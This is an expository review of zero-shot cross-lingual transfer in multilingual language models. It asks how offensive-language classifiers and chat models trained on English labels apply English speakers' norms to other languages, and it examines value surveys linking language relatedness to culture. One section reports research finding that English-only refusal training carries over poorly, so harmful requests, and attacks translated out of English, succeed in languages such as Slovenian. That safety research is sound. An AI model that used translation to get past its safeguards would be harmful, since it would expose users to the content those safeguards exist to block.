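# Zero-shot cross-lingual transfer and the cultural values it can carry between languages

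## What zero-shot cross-lingual transfer is and how values are measured

Zero-shot cross-lingual transfer is a way to build software for languages that lack labelled training data. Developers train a multilingual language model on labelled examples in one language, the source language, and then use it in another, the target language, for which it saw no labelled examples. It is commonly used to detect offensive language, because researchers have many English social media posts that annotators marked as offensive or inoffensive, but few or none in most other languages. A developer who needs a Danish filter can therefore train a classifier on the English posts and run it on Danish ones. The method works surprisingly well on many tasks, but detecting offensive language is harder because it is a norm-laden task, meaning that the correct answer depends on a community's social judgement. Danes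 and Americans may label the same remark differently.

*ANDES at SemEval-2020 Task 12* (2020), an entry in a research competition on offensive language, describes a classifier built on Multilingual BERT (mBERT), a Google model that covers 104 languages. The team trained the classifier on posts in one language and tested it on posts in the others. Transfer failed for most language pairs. English to Danish was the exception, which the team attributed mainly to words the two languages share. Ranasinghe and Zampieri (2021), in *Multilingual Offensive Language Identification for Low-resource Languages*, were more optimistic. They used English datasets to build classifiers for Bengali, Danish, Greek, Hindi and Spanish, with F1 scores from 0.75 for Spanish to 0.87 for Greek (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and balances missed cases against false alarms). A score of 0.87 means the classifier agreed closely with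 the people who annotated the Greek test posts, but it is evidence about Greek readers in general only to the extent that those annotators resemble them.

### The steps, and the alternatives

The process starts with multilingual pre-training, in which developers train a model on unlabelled text in many languages, typically by having it predict missing words. This requires no translations. Philippy, Guo and Haddadan (2023) point out in *Towards a Common Understanding of Contributing Factors for Cross-Lingual Transfer* that mBERT and its successor XLM-R trained on separate single-language collections with no explicit signal linking them, yet still developed internal representations that languages partly share. Researchers still dispute why this happens. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it on a much smaller set of labelled examples, all in the source language, until it reliably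 produces the labels. Finally, they run the fine-tuned model on target-language text without any more training.

"Zero-shot" means only that the model has had no labelled examples in the target language. It has usually processed plenty of unlabelled text in that language, and transfer works much better when it has. *Analyzing the Effect of Linguistic Similarity on Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Blaschke, Fedzechkina and ter Hoeve, 2025) trained topic classifiers in 194 languages on mBERT's representations and tested them across languages. Accuracy averaged 68.3% when mBERT's pre-training had included both the source and target languages, and 46.5% when it had included only the target. With only the source included, it was 36.1%, hardly better than the 33.2% with neither.

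Developers have other options when labelled data in the target language is scarce. In translate-train, they machine-translate the labelled source examples into the target language and train on the result. In translate-test, they keep the classifier in the source language and translate each incoming post before classifying it. Translate-test often works better. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, a systematic review by Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), cites work on toxicity detection in which translating and then classifying beat multilingual classifiers for most low-resource languages (those with little digital text or labelled data).

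Both translation methods assume that a label still applies after the text is translated, as García Ferrero (2024) states explicitly in *Cross-lingual Transfer for Low-Resource Natural Language Processing*. This is uncontroversial for a sentence about Brazil winning the World Cup labelled "sports", but much less certain for an insult. A better translation system would not solve the problem, because the label would still record what the source-language annotators thought.

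In few-shot transfer, by contrast, the developer adds a small number of labelled target-language examples to the fine-tuning, so at least some of the judgements come from the target community. The ANDES team got reasonable performance in Danish with about a hundred examples. Terminology varies a little, and the review *Cross-lingual Offensive Language Detection* (2024) counts training on source data alone and training on a mixture as the same cross-lingual step.

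### How much of the skill carries over

A raw score in the target language is hard to interpret, because some languages have harder test sets than others. Turc, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Primacy of English in Zero-shot Cross-lingual Transfer*, deal with this by dividing by what a home-trained model achieves. Their relative zero-shot ability of a source language S for a target language T is

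Z(S → T) = E(M_S, T) / E(M_T, T)

where M_S is the model fine-tuned on labels in S, M_T is the same pre-trained model fine-tuned on labels in T, and E is an ordinary score such as accuracy, measured on the T test set in both cases. Suppose an English-trained classifier labels 72% of Danish test posts correctly and a Danish-trained one labels 80% correctly. Then Z is 72/80, or 0.90: English labels recover nine tenths of what Danish labels would have given.

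Turc and colleagues computed this ratio for a reasoning task, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. From English to Swahili, it was 81.2% with mBERT and 94.0% with mT5, a later Google model. These figures may somewhat overstate how well English transfers, because the Swahili training set was itself machine-translated from English, and a poor translation would lower the denominator. The numerator and denominator also use the same test labels. In a norm-laden task, if someone translated those labels from English along with the posts, Z can be close to 1 whatever Swahili speakers think.

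### Why developers use it, and why they look for a related language

Developers use zero-shot transfer mainly because of cost. People speak more than 6,000 languages, and most organisations cannot afford to pay annotators to label thousands of examples in each one for every task. The developer of an international product often does not know in advance which languages its users will write in. English became the default source language partly through habit. Turc and colleagues note that two popular multilingual benchmarks, XTREME and XGLUE, include only English training data even where the original datasets offered other languages, and that most later studies did the same. In experiments by Turc and colleagues, German and Russian were often better sources than English.

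Developers who can choose a source language are usually advised to pick one close to the target, because shared words and similar grammar should help the model. *Cross-lingual Offensive Language Identification for Low Resource Languages* (2021) follows this advice for Marathi, an Indian language, by training on posts in the related languages Hindi and Bengali. Hindi gave the best results. Speakers of related languages may not share the same values, however, and developers tend not to consider this when choosing a source.

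Languages can be "close" in several senses, each with its own measure of linguistic distance. To measure closeness in the family tree, Blaschke and colleagues trace each language's path down from the root of its family and calculate the share of branching points that two paths have in common. Linguists have documented some families in far finer detail than others, so the same score can represent different degrees of relatedness.

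Another basis is vocabulary. A simple version divides the number of words that two text collections share by the total number of distinct words across the two. Differences in script badly distort this measure. Hindi and Urdu are largely the same language in everyday speech, but their written forms share almost no strings of letters. Philippy and colleagues also found that studies contradict each other on whether vocabulary overlap predicts successful transfer. They suggest that overlap matters most when the two languages differ in word order.

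Grammatical measures compare languages using databases of features, such as whether the verb comes before the object. One such database, Grambank, has 195 features. The weakness of these measures is missing data. With lang2vec, a widely used tool that merges several databases, Blaschke and colleagues could compare on average only 63% of the syntactic features for a pair of languages. They avoided the tool's ready-made distances because the software wrongly returns the maximum distance for some languages.

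The measures overlap but are not interchangeable. In the same study, family relatedness and vocabulary similarity correlated at 0.87, but each correlated with Grambank's grammatical similarity at only about 0.57. The best predictor of transfer varied by task.

### Measuring values

Researchers usually use surveys to measure cultural distance, which is how far apart two populations are in values and norms. The largest such survey is the World Values Survey (WVS), which has run since 1981. According to the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey (WVS)* page, it has covered over 120 countries with almost 90% of the world's population. The questionnaire for the current eighth wave covers attitudes to gender, family and religion, social tolerance, ethical norms, political trust, migration and other topics (World Values Survey, 2025). In a typical item, respondents rate on a ten-point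 scale how justifiable something is, such as divorce.

The European Values Study's *New dataset versions* notice describes a combined dataset of more than 156,000 respondents from 102 surveys between 2017 and 2022, or roughly 1,500 per survey. That is enough for a national average, but it leaves a small sample for a minority that speaks a different language from most of the country.

Political scientists Ronald Inglehart, who founded the WVS, and Christian Welzel condensed the answers into two axes. According to the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), the axis from traditional to secular-rational values tracks how important religious doctrine is in a society, and the axis from survival to self-expression values tracks how free people are from family obligations when planning their lives. Each country is a point on the resulting map, and the distance between two points is a crude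 measure of cultural distance. The association reports that countries' relative positions have been very stable since the early 1980s, even as most populations have shifted towards secular-rational and self-expression values. It calls this shift an "emancipatory moral progression", which is a value judgment.

Two numbers per country leave out a lot, but a more serious problem is that comparing averages assumes a question measures the same attitude everywhere, a property statisticians call measurement invariance. *Chapter 3 Measurement Invariance*, from an online textbook, cites studies by Alemán and Woods (2016) and Sokolov (2018) which found that Inglehart's value scales are not comparable across all countries. Welzel and co-authors replied that such failures are inconclusive and of little consequence. *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, by Meuleman, Żółtak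 and colleagues, responds that key parts of that defence are conceptually and statistically wrong. A wide gap between two countries on the map is probably real whichever side is right, but a narrow one may only reflect how people in each place understood the question.

The other common yardstick is the work of the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede, who scored countries on six dimensions:

- power distance (how readily people accept unequal power)
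- individualism as against collectivism
- uncertainty avoidance (discomfort with ambiguity)
- masculinity as against femininity (roughly, competition as against care)
- long-term orientation
- indulgence as against restraint

Hofstede's first four dimensions came from surveys of employees at IBM, where he once worked, according to Social Science Space. Staff of a single multinational are an odd sample of a nation, and not all of the dimensions have held up. *A test of Hofstede's model of culture following his own approach* found that revised versions of individualism and long-term orientation replicated well, but advised researchers to reconsider using uncertainty avoidance and masculinity. A study that averages all six dimensions into one distance therefore includes some doubtful measures.

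Even a perfect values survey would cover only part of culture. The survey article by Liu, Gurevych and Korhonen, *Culturally Aware and Adapted NLP* (2025), lists values as one element alongside norms, everyday knowledge, dialect, social relationships and styles of communication, such as whether people refuse a request with a plain "no". It also finds that most research on culture in language technology defines cultures by standard language or country. These boundaries are convenient but often wrong. Tofu pudding is typically sweet in southern China and salty in the north, and people who share a language can disagree about which posts are hateful. Spanish is the language of about twenty countries, and India is a single point on the Inglehart-Welzel map despite having hundreds of languages, so any claim about the values of "Spanish" or "Hindi" has to specify which speakers it covers.

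### Chat models depend on the same transfer

Developers build a chat model such as ChatGPT or Claude in a similar order to a two-label classifier. They first pre-train it on text in many languages, then use a much smaller body of data to teach it which answers people prefer and which requests to refuse. Where this second body of data is mostly in English, the answers the model favors and the requests it refuses in Hausa or Slovenian depend on zero-shot transfer.

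By most accounts, safety training is largely in English. Mustafa and Wu (2026) describe it as English-centric in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, and Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, found a growing language gap across nearly 300 publications. The exact mix of languages in commercial models' training is harder to establish because, as *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025) notes, most developers do not disclose enough to show whether their preference data included other languages.

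Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, tested how well safety training in English carries over to other languages. They took two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 that others had modified to stop refusing harmful requests, and retrained them on pairs of replies in which a refusal was marked as the better one. After training on English pairs alone, the larger model gave harmful answers to almost none of the English test requests but to 19.8% of the Slovenian ones, and to 5.1% on average across twelve European languages. Training on pairs in all twelve languages lowered the average to 0.5%. The comparison is not quite fair, because the multilingual set was twelve times as big, and English-only training did slightly better with the smaller model (2.5% against 3.5%). Still, the Slovenian result suggests that a rule taught in English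 may not hold in every language. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), which covers 60 languages, likewise found that attacks that fail in English succeed against several models once translated.

Those are cases of too little transfer, but preferences can also transfer very well. Many developers train a reward model, a separate model that scores replies the way human raters would, and use its scores to steer the chat model. In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on ratings in one language and used them to steer models in another, on summarising and open-ended conversation. In the best results, human judges preferred the steered model's output to the unsteered model's in 70% of cases or more. English was most often the best source language. They argue that this should work because "good English generations are still good when translated into Spanish",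 though they acknowledge in a footnote that people's judgments may differ more across languages where culture-specific factors are involved.

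## Theory: how a transferred model applies one community's norms to another

A classifier trained on English speakers' judgements will tend to apply them to Danish text, and the better it handles Danish, the more faithfully it will do so. This is because the model learns what sentences mean during pre-training, then learns which meanings to flag during fine-tuning, using only the source community's labels.

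### One boundary for two languages

A multilingual model turns each sentence into a vector, a long list of numbers that we can picture as a point in space. Pre-training tends to place sentences with the same meaning near each other whatever their language, but only roughly. *Multi-lingual and Multi-cultural Figurative Language Understanding* (Kabra, Liu et al., 2023) plotted XLM-R's vectors for English and Swahili sentences and found that the points still grouped by language.

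Fine-tuning then divides the space in two. In the simplest case, the classifier computes

score(x) = w · v(x) + b

where v(x) is the vector for message x, and flags the message if the score is above zero. Training picks the weights w and the constant b so that the flagged region matches the source annotators' labels as closely as possible. It usually adjusts the vectors too, but towards the same goal. When a Danish message arrives, the model computes its vector and applies the same w and b. If the vector lies close to that of an equivalent English message, the Danish message gets the label that English-speaking annotators would have given. No Dane's judgement went into any of these numbers.

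This does no harm if Danes would have chosen the same label. To separate the cases, let m be the content of a message, f_S(m) the label the source community would give it, and f_T(m) the label the target community would give it (1 for offensive, 0 for inoffensive). Let h(m) be the model's label when the message is in the target language. Over all the messages that people in the target community write, define three shares:

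- L, where the model departs from the source community's label (h ≠ f_S)
- C, where the two communities disagree (f_S ≠ f_T), which is the concept shift
- B, where both of these happen at once

The model's error rate by local labels is then

E = L + C − 2B

The subtraction is needed because, with only two labels, two departures cancel out. If the communities disagree on a message and the model misreads it, the model gives the local answer by accident. L includes some mistakes that the classifier would make even in its source language. The language gap is the amount by which L exceeds those mistakes.

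More text or a larger model can reduce L. But once L reaches zero, B is also zero and E equals C, which does not depend on the model. Better language understanding can raise the error rate if the misreadings it fixes were mostly on disputed messages.

Learning theorists have a more general version. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, restate a 2019 bound on a classifier's error in a new setting:

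target error ≤ source error + input shift + label disagreement

Input shift measures how different the two sets of messages are, and label disagreement is the average gap between the two label functions. Chen and Xia also point out a flaw in this bound. If some target messages are unlike anything in the source data, the source label function has no definite value for them, so the disagreement is undefined. For example, American annotators have no settled view on a jibe about a Danish town councillor. The classifier will still label it, but by extrapolating from American norms about other things. Chen and Xia instead compare labels across pairs of nearby source and target examples. This measure is always defined, but it depends on what counts as nearby.

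Aligning languages more closely does not help when their communities disagree about what is offensive, and can make transfer worse. For example, one community might consider 10% of its messages offensive and the other 25%. If the vectors representing the two sets of messages have exactly the same distribution, any classifier must flag the same share of both, so its error rates on the two sets must add up to at least 15 percentage points. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) proves a general form of this result and concludes that methods which align the data and minimise source error are "fundamentally flawed" when label distributions differ.

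### Do communities really label the same content differently?

The argument matters only if C is well above zero. The cleanest evidence comes from comparing countries' labels in a single language. For *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023) had people in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States label the same 1,580 English posts as hateful or not, using the same definitions. Five people in each country labelled each post, and the majority decided that country's label. All five countries agreed on only 56.2% of the posts. Pairs of countries agreed on 78.8% on average, ranging from 74.0% for Singapore and South Africa to 83.7% for Australia and Britain.

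Some of this is ordinary disagreement between individuals, which a majority vote among five annotators does not eliminate. To check for this, Lee and colleagues repeatedly drew random groups of annotators from the whole pool. These groups agreed with each other more often than countries did, so nationality accounts for part of the disagreement. Agreement was also lower between countries further apart on an index of cultural distance (a correlation of −0.66), but five countries give only ten pairs to compare.

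Disagreement also clusters by topic. *Multi3Hate* (2024), which collected labels for the same memes from several countries, found that pairs of countries agreed on 78% of memes about religion but only 61% of those about LGBTQ+ people. When seven people with ties to both India and the United States were asked why the two countries' labels differed, ambiguous annotation accounted for only 10.3% of their explanations. Clustering matters because an average error rate can look tolerable even when most of the errors affect one group.

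### A worked example

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 messages in the target language, the two communities would label 100 differently. A minority group wrote 200 of the messages, including 80 of those 100, perhaps because its members casually use a word among themselves that the source annotators consider a slur. In this example, the model understands the language perfectly and gives every message the label the source community would give it.

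| Who wrote the messages | Messages | Disputed | Error rate by local labels | Error rate by translated source labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority group | 200 | 80 | 40% | 0% |
| Everyone else | 800 | 20 | 2.5% | 0% |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 0% |

The model is 90% accurate when scored against local labels, which many developers would accept. But it misclassifies about two in five of the minority group's messages, 16 times the rate for everyone else. If the developer instead builds the test set by translating source-language messages along with their labels, the model scores 100%. The imported norms then go unnoticed because nobody collected the local labels that would reveal them.

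A real model would also misread some messages. If it departs from the source label on 50 of the 1,000, and 5 of those are disputed, it gets 45 undisputed and 95 disputed messages wrong, an error rate of 14%. A developer who sees 86% accuracy may well conclude that the model needs more text in the target language, but that could raise accuracy to at most 90%.

In *XHATE-999*, Glavaš, Karan and Vulić (2020) used a translated test set to measure how much accuracy a classifier of abusive language loses when the language changes but the topic does not. They replaced English messages that relied on very local knowledge, then had the resulting 999 messages translated into Albanian, Croatian, German, Russian and Turkish. They told translators to preserve the level of abuse, inventing an equivalent insult where a literal translation would be weaker. De la Peña Sarracén, Litschko and colleagues (2023)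 followed the same practice when they added Spanish in *Vicinal Risk Minimization for Few-Shot Cross-lingual Transfer in Abusive Language Detection*.

The translators were native speakers, so the labels are probably more valid locally than those of a machine-translated set. But their edits move the test towards content the two communities agree on. De la Peña Sarracén and colleagues report that mBERT's F1 score falls from 0.81 in English to 0.72 in German and 0.36 in Turkish. This drop is a fair estimate of the language gap but contains almost no information about concept shift.

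### An attempt to measure the two gaps

Kabra and colleagues tried to estimate both gaps, using metaphors rather than insults. They asked native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian, Javanese, Kannada, Sundanese, Swahili and Yoruba to write pairs of figurative sentences that start with the same words but mean different things, along with the plain meaning of each. This produced 6,366 expressions. The model must choose the right meaning from two options, so guessing scores about 50%. In one Indonesian item, a woman's hair is compared to vermicelli, and the model must choose whether it is curly or straight.

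The researchers fine-tuned models on English metaphors only, then tested them on each language twice, first on the original sentences and then on machine translations into English. Translation removes the need to understand Swahili, so they took any improvement as the language gap. They attributed the remaining shortfall, compared with the model's score on metaphors written in English, to concept shift. The large version of XLM-R scored 81.5% in English and did as follows elsewhere:

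| Language | Original (%) | Translated into English (%) | Language gap (points) | Concept shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 67.6 | 67.8 | 0.2 | 13.7 |
| Indonesian | 78.1 | 77.5 | −0.6 | 4.0 |
| Javanese | 60.9 | 68.1 | 7.2 | 13.4 |
| Kannada | 58.1 | 63.7 | 5.6 | 17.8 |
| Sundanese | 60.4 | 70.1 | 9.7 | 11.4 |
| Swahili | 58.2 | 75.3 | 17.1 | 6.2 |

Concept shift was the larger gap in every language except Swahili. The same was true of a smaller XLM-R, mBERT and a version of GPT-3. The last two also covered Yoruba, which XLM-R was not trained on.

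Swahili may be the exception because its speakers built metaphors from many of the same things as English speakers, including general terms for nature and Christian references. The objects in metaphors tended to overlap most between languages of the same region. Kannada, for example, was closest to Hindi, although the two belong to different language families.

The concept-shift figures are probably too high, because the method counts translation errors as concept shift. The clearest example is Yoruba, where mBERT scored 50.5% on the original sentences and 50.6% on the translations, both at chance level, yet the method computes a concept shift of 20 points. Poor translation seems a more likely explanation than metaphors so foreign that they reduce the model to chance. In the other languages, too, XLM-R got 15.5% of items right in the original but wrong after translation. Kabra and colleagues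 acknowledge that they may have overestimated concept shift.

Their "concept shift" is also broader than C in the formula above. One Hindi item says that life is sweet *gulkand*, a rose-petal preserve. An American who knew what gulkand was would presumably agree with Hindi speakers that this means life is good, so the model lacks a fact rather than the right norm. An example from the researchers' pilot study, "as classic as pancakes for breakfast", is closer to a true disagreement. It means "very classic" to an American but would suggest the opposite to most people in Japan. The study does not separate missing facts from differing norms. Adding up to 50 labelled pairs from the target language usually raised accuracy by less than a point, as one would expect if the model lacked many unrelated facts, since a few examples cannot supply them all. The results show that understanding the words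 is often not enough, but they do not measure the disagreement over offensive language.

### Good translations can still be poor training data

Translating the training data into the target language may not avoid the problem, because even accurate translations can differ from what people write. García-Ferrero, Agerri and Rigau (2022) found this in *Model and Data Transfer for Cross-Lingual Sequence Labelling in Zero-Resource Settings*, where one task was to find the words in restaurant reviews that name the thing under review. The translation system correctly rendered "service" as *servicio*, but Spanish reviewers also use *trato* and *atención*, which appeared as labelled words 54 and 35 times in the real Spanish training data and never in the translated data. For "place", the real reviews had *sitio* 41 times and *lugar* 19 times, while the translations had *sitio* twice and *lugar* 91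 times.

The large XLM-R had an F1 score of 73.7 when trained on Spanish translations, and 79.3 when trained on the English originals and transferred directly. Other translation systems did little better. Software had attached the labels to the Spanish words, but having people do this by hand raised the score only to 75.1, so misplaced labels were not the main problem. The detailed error analysis covers only English and Spanish, and the mismatch is in vocabulary rather than values.

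When a task depends on social norms, translation can also change how strong a message is. *Data Bootstrapping Approaches to Improve Low Resource Abusive Language Detection* (2022), on Indian languages, reports that machine translation tones down abusive posts. The translated post keeps its abusive label, so a classifier trained on the translations could learn to flag language that neither community finds abusive. In those experiments, too, direct transfer beat training on translations in every language.

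### Concepts with no counterpart

Everything so far assumes that a message has some content m that both communities could judge. Hsieh and Lian (2026), in *Language Unalignability*, argue that this assumption fails for certain concepts, including honorifics, the forms some languages use to mark respect or rank. Their example is the Mandarin phrase *xīnkǔ le*, roughly "you've worked hard". A boss can say it to a subordinate, a colleague to a colleague, or a customer to a waiter, and people also use it ironically. Each use has a different social meaning, and translating the phrase as "good job" loses these differences.

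Hsieh and Lian represent a concept as a cloud of vectors, one for each context in which people use the expression. A good mapping between two languages should map the centre of one cloud to the centre of the other and preserve which uses are neighbours. They call a pair of concepts unalignable if no mapping can do both within a chosen tolerance. They argue that most translation benchmarks test only something like the first condition.

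If they are right, some errors do not fit the two-function account. Two Korean requests to a teacher might differ only in the verb ending, one polite and one rude. Both would become "please look at this" in English, and English annotators would call both inoffensive. Their labels would contain nothing about the distinction, so a classifier trained on them would probably miss the rude request. This error would not come from an opposing norm, because English speakers have none about Korean verb endings.

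Hsieh and Lian have not tested this directly. Their evidence comes from neighbouring questions:

- **Translation quality.** Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores across 204 languages varied with language family and with how much digital text a language has, but not significantly with its script. The test used ten sentences per language, and separate analyses of family and resources cannot show which one matters.
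- **Linguistic puzzles.** Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores also varied by language family, which may again partly reflect resources.
- **Yami, an endangered language of Taiwan.** Nine models' internal activity grouped Yami with related languages and others with little digital text. Restricting part of the training to neurons chosen for their association with Yami improved translation no more than choosing neurons at random.

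None of these experiments measures honorifics. The plot comparing the clouds for *xīnkǔ le* and "good job" uses synthetic data. Hsieh and Lian's four measures for diagnosing unalignable concepts are only proposals, and their claim that models will handle informal Mandarin worse than formal Mandarin is a prediction. The argument about honorifics is plausible on linguistic grounds, but nobody yet knows how many errors it explains.

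### Other explanations for poor transfer

A classifier can do badly in a new language without importing any norms, because it may have been trained on too little text in that language. Current models still have this problem. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (da Silva and Eicher, 2026) gave five models the same content and questions in different languages, and found that answers were worse on average across 16 languages than in English. Puzzles with no cultural content can help isolate the effect of limited training text. In *XLGoBench* (2026), which uses algorithmic puzzles, the gaps were largest in Tamil and Telugu. If a model solves such puzzles as well in the new language as in the original one but still mislabels insults, a lack of training text is a less likely explanation, although puzzles do not test slang.

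Topics can also differ. A classifier trained on arguments about American elections may fail on Turkish posts about football because its training data contained no football insults in any language.

Annotators may also have followed different instructions. García-Ferrero and colleagues found that annotators for one task labelled *Gobierno* ("Government") as the name of an organisation in the Spanish data, but did not label the equivalent word in the English data. A model that follows the English convention will score lower in Spanish, even though the two conventions don't reflect different values.

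Differences between datasets can outweigh differences between languages. In *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained mBERT on one English dataset and tested it on another that covers English, French and Arabic. They took the drop in F1 on the second dataset's English posts as the effect of changing datasets, and any further drop on the French or Arabic posts as the effect of changing language. The dataset effect was much larger. It includes differences in instructions, topics and the share of offensive posts, and the method assumes that these have the same effect in each language. That is doubtful, because inoffensive posts made up 12% of the English test set and 27% of the Arabic one. Still, researchers who compared only the first English dataset with the Arabic one could easily have attributed the loss to language or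 culture, when most of it arose between the two English datasets. For similar reasons, *When Does Hate Transfer?* (Bokaei, Magdy and Webber, 2026), which measured transfer among 14 languages, treats shared culture as a hypothesis rather than a finding.

A better experiment would have people in both communities label the same carefully translated messages under the same instructions. Comparing random groups of annotators, as Lee and colleagues did, would show how much disagreement to expect by chance. The researchers would then use the local labels to compare the model's error rates on disputed messages, which the two communities label differently, and on the rest. If the model processes the language poorly, it should make many mistakes on both. If it applies the source community's norms, it should be wrong on nearly all the disputed messages and few of the others, as in the worked example,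 where it is wrong on all 100 disputed messages and none of the other 900. The researchers could also retrain the same model on local labels. If most of the errors on disputed messages then disappear, they came from the source labels and not from poor processing of the language.

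## Surveys: do speakers of related languages share values?

Populations that speak related languages tend to have more similar values than populations that do not. But there are so many exceptions that relatedness is a weak guide to whether two particular countries share values, and a weaker one to whether they share a particular norm. Developers often choose a source language that is close to the target, which would also keep concept shift small if speakers of related languages reliably shared values.

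The best evidence comes from surveys, mainly the World Values Survey. This evidence is indirect because the survey covers matters such as divorce and obedience rather than which insults are offensive. Still, when people from five countries labelled the same English posts, those from culturally closer countries tended to agree more, so broad values are probably somewhat related to such labels.

### How to measure the two distances

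The economists Spolaore and Wacziarg (2015), in *Ancestry, Language and Culture*, measured linguistic and cultural distance between countries around the world. For language, they used a family tree. French and Italian both descend through the branches Indo-European, Italic, Romance and Italo-Western before they part, so they have four branching points, or nodes, in common. The distance is

linguistic distance = √((15 − common nodes) / 15)

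where 15 is the largest number of common nodes in the data. For French and Italian this is √(11/15), or 0.86. Two countries with the same language have a distance of 0, and languages from different families have a distance of 1. The square root makes differences among close relatives count for more. Going from 15 common nodes to 14 raises the distance from 0 to 0.26, while going from one to none raises it only from 0.97 to 1.

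Because many countries have several languages, Spolaore and Wacziarg calculated the expected number of common nodes between the languages of two people picked at random, one from each country.

The formula counts splits in the tree and ignores when they happened, so an ancient split can count the same as a recent one. It also treats all unrelated languages as equally far apart. For example, Finnish is no closer to Swedish than to Yoruba. The average distance across 12,246 pairs of countries is 0.97, so the measure barely distinguishes most pairs.

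To compare values, the study started with the difference between two countries' answers to each survey question. If 20% of people in one country and 50% in another say yes, the distance on that question is 0.30. For questions with more than two answers, the study squared the difference in the share of people choosing each answer, added the squares and took the square root. It then put all the questions on a common scale and added up the distances. This part of the study covered 74 countries, which form 2,701 pairs, and only 98 questions had answers from all 74.

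### A weak link between pairs

Spolaore and Wacziarg report that distances in language, religion and values all rise together, but that "the correlations among them are not large". Their tables relate each of the three to genetic distance, which they use to estimate how long ago two populations had common ancestors. They calculate it from genes that change at random over time, so it is a clock and does not imply that genes cause values. The correlations are as follows:

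| Type of distance | Correlation with genetic distance |
|---|---|
| Language (family tree) | 0.22 |
| Religion | 0.18 |
| Values, all 98 questions | 0.27 |
| Values: politics and society | 0.30 |
| Values: perceptions of life | 0.24 |
| Values: religion and morals | 0.22 |
| Values: national identity | 0.13 |
| Values: work | 0.07 |
| Values: family | 0.03 |

A correlation of 0.27 means that ancestry accounts for about 7% of the variation in how far apart countries' values are. If ancestry were the only link between language and values, their correlation would be about 0.22 × 0.27, or 0.06. The real figure could well be higher, because languages and values also spread together through conquest and trade.

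The differences between topics matter just as much. The correlation for family questions is statistically indistinguishable from zero, both before and after adjusting for geography. This result rests on only seven questions, but it suggests that two populations with closely related languages can agree about politics more than most pairs do without being any more likely to agree about family life.

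### A strong link across the whole map

Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023), in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, found a much stronger connection. They combined the world's language families into one tree and calculated how close each pair of nations was on it, counting every language that at least one person in a thousand speaks. They then estimated how much of the variation in values between nations follows this closeness and how much follows geography.

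In data from 116 nations between 1981 and 2019, linguistic relatedness accounted for roughly half of the variation between nations on the Inglehart-Welzel axis from traditional to secular values, and about 80% on the axis from survival to self-expression values. Geography clearly mattered for traditional values, but it accounted for only about 20% of the variation in survival values, and the evidence that it had any effect on them was inconclusive.

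Some attitudes follow the language tree less closely. When Claessens and colleagues reanalysed an earlier study of confidence in institutions, they estimated that only 7% of the variation followed the tree, although the sample was small and anything up to 53% was plausible.

The two teams measured different things, so these results need not contradict the weak correlations in the previous study. Spolaore and Wacziarg's correlations describe how well one distance predicts another, pair by pair. Claessens and colleagues estimated how much of the overall variation belongs to a component that linguistic relatives share. That component can be large even if most pairs of relatives share only part of it.

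### Why a strong link leaves so many exceptions

If relatedness accounted for 80% of the variation in some value, and two countries had a linguistic closeness of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the expected correlation between their scores would be 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4, leaving geography aside. If scores followed a bell curve, the typical gap between two such countries would be √(1 − 0.4), or 77%, of the typical gap between two unrelated ones. A related pair picked at random would be further apart than an unrelated pair about 42% of the time, compared with 50% if relatedness made no difference. With a closeness of 0.9, this would still happen 31% of the time.

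A researcher with data on a hundred countries can easily detect the pattern, but it doesn't help a developer much with a single pair of languages, such as Danish and English or Hindi and Bengali.

Exceptions would be common even if people got all their values from their ancestors. Spolaore and Wacziarg illustrate this with a simple model in which a population's values are a point on a line, and the point moves one step up or down at random in each period. Populations 1 and 2 separated one period ago, and population 3 split from their ancestor a period earlier. On average, populations 1 and 2 end up one step apart, and populations 1 and 3 end up one and a half steps apart. But of the 32 equally likely combinations of steps, population 1 ends up closer to population 2 in only 12. It is equally far from both in 14 and closer to population 3 in 6.

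Real populations also copy their neighbours, convert to new religions and live under new governments, all of which can override inheritance.

### What relatedness stands in for

Relatedness probably predicts values mostly because countries with related languages often have other things in common. Kyritsis, Matthews and colleagues (2022), in *Shared cultural ancestry predicts the global diffusion of democracy*, describe two ways this can happen. One is direct inheritance, as when Canada, Australia and New Zealand got much of their political and legal systems from Britain. The other is that new ideas spread more easily between similar societies, as when protest moved between neighbours with closely related languages and religions in the Arab Spring.

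Countries with related languages have had more similar levels of democracy, particularly over the last 50 years, according to a study of 221 modern and historical nations. Neither geography nor speaking the same language today explained this, which suggests that the cause is shared history rather than the ability to talk to each other.

People can also speak a language that most of their ancestors did not. Spolaore and Wacziarg, in *Ancestry and culture*, give the example of Latin America, where many Spanish speakers descend from Amerindian populations. Similarly, the conquerors who brought Hungarian to Hungary left few genetic traces, and Hungarians are genetically close to Slavic populations such as the Poles, whose language belongs to a different family. In such cases, the language tree accurately shows where the language came from but may be misleading about where its speakers' other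 traditions came from.

Empire is one reason why countries that share a language often share institutions too, and it may account for much of the apparent effect of language. Bonikowski, in *Cross-National Interaction and Cultural Similarity*, compared pairs of countries on religious tradition, region, linguistic heritage and imperial history. Of these four, only having belonged to the same empire significantly predicted cultural similarity. Trade and joint membership of international organisations were also strong predictors.

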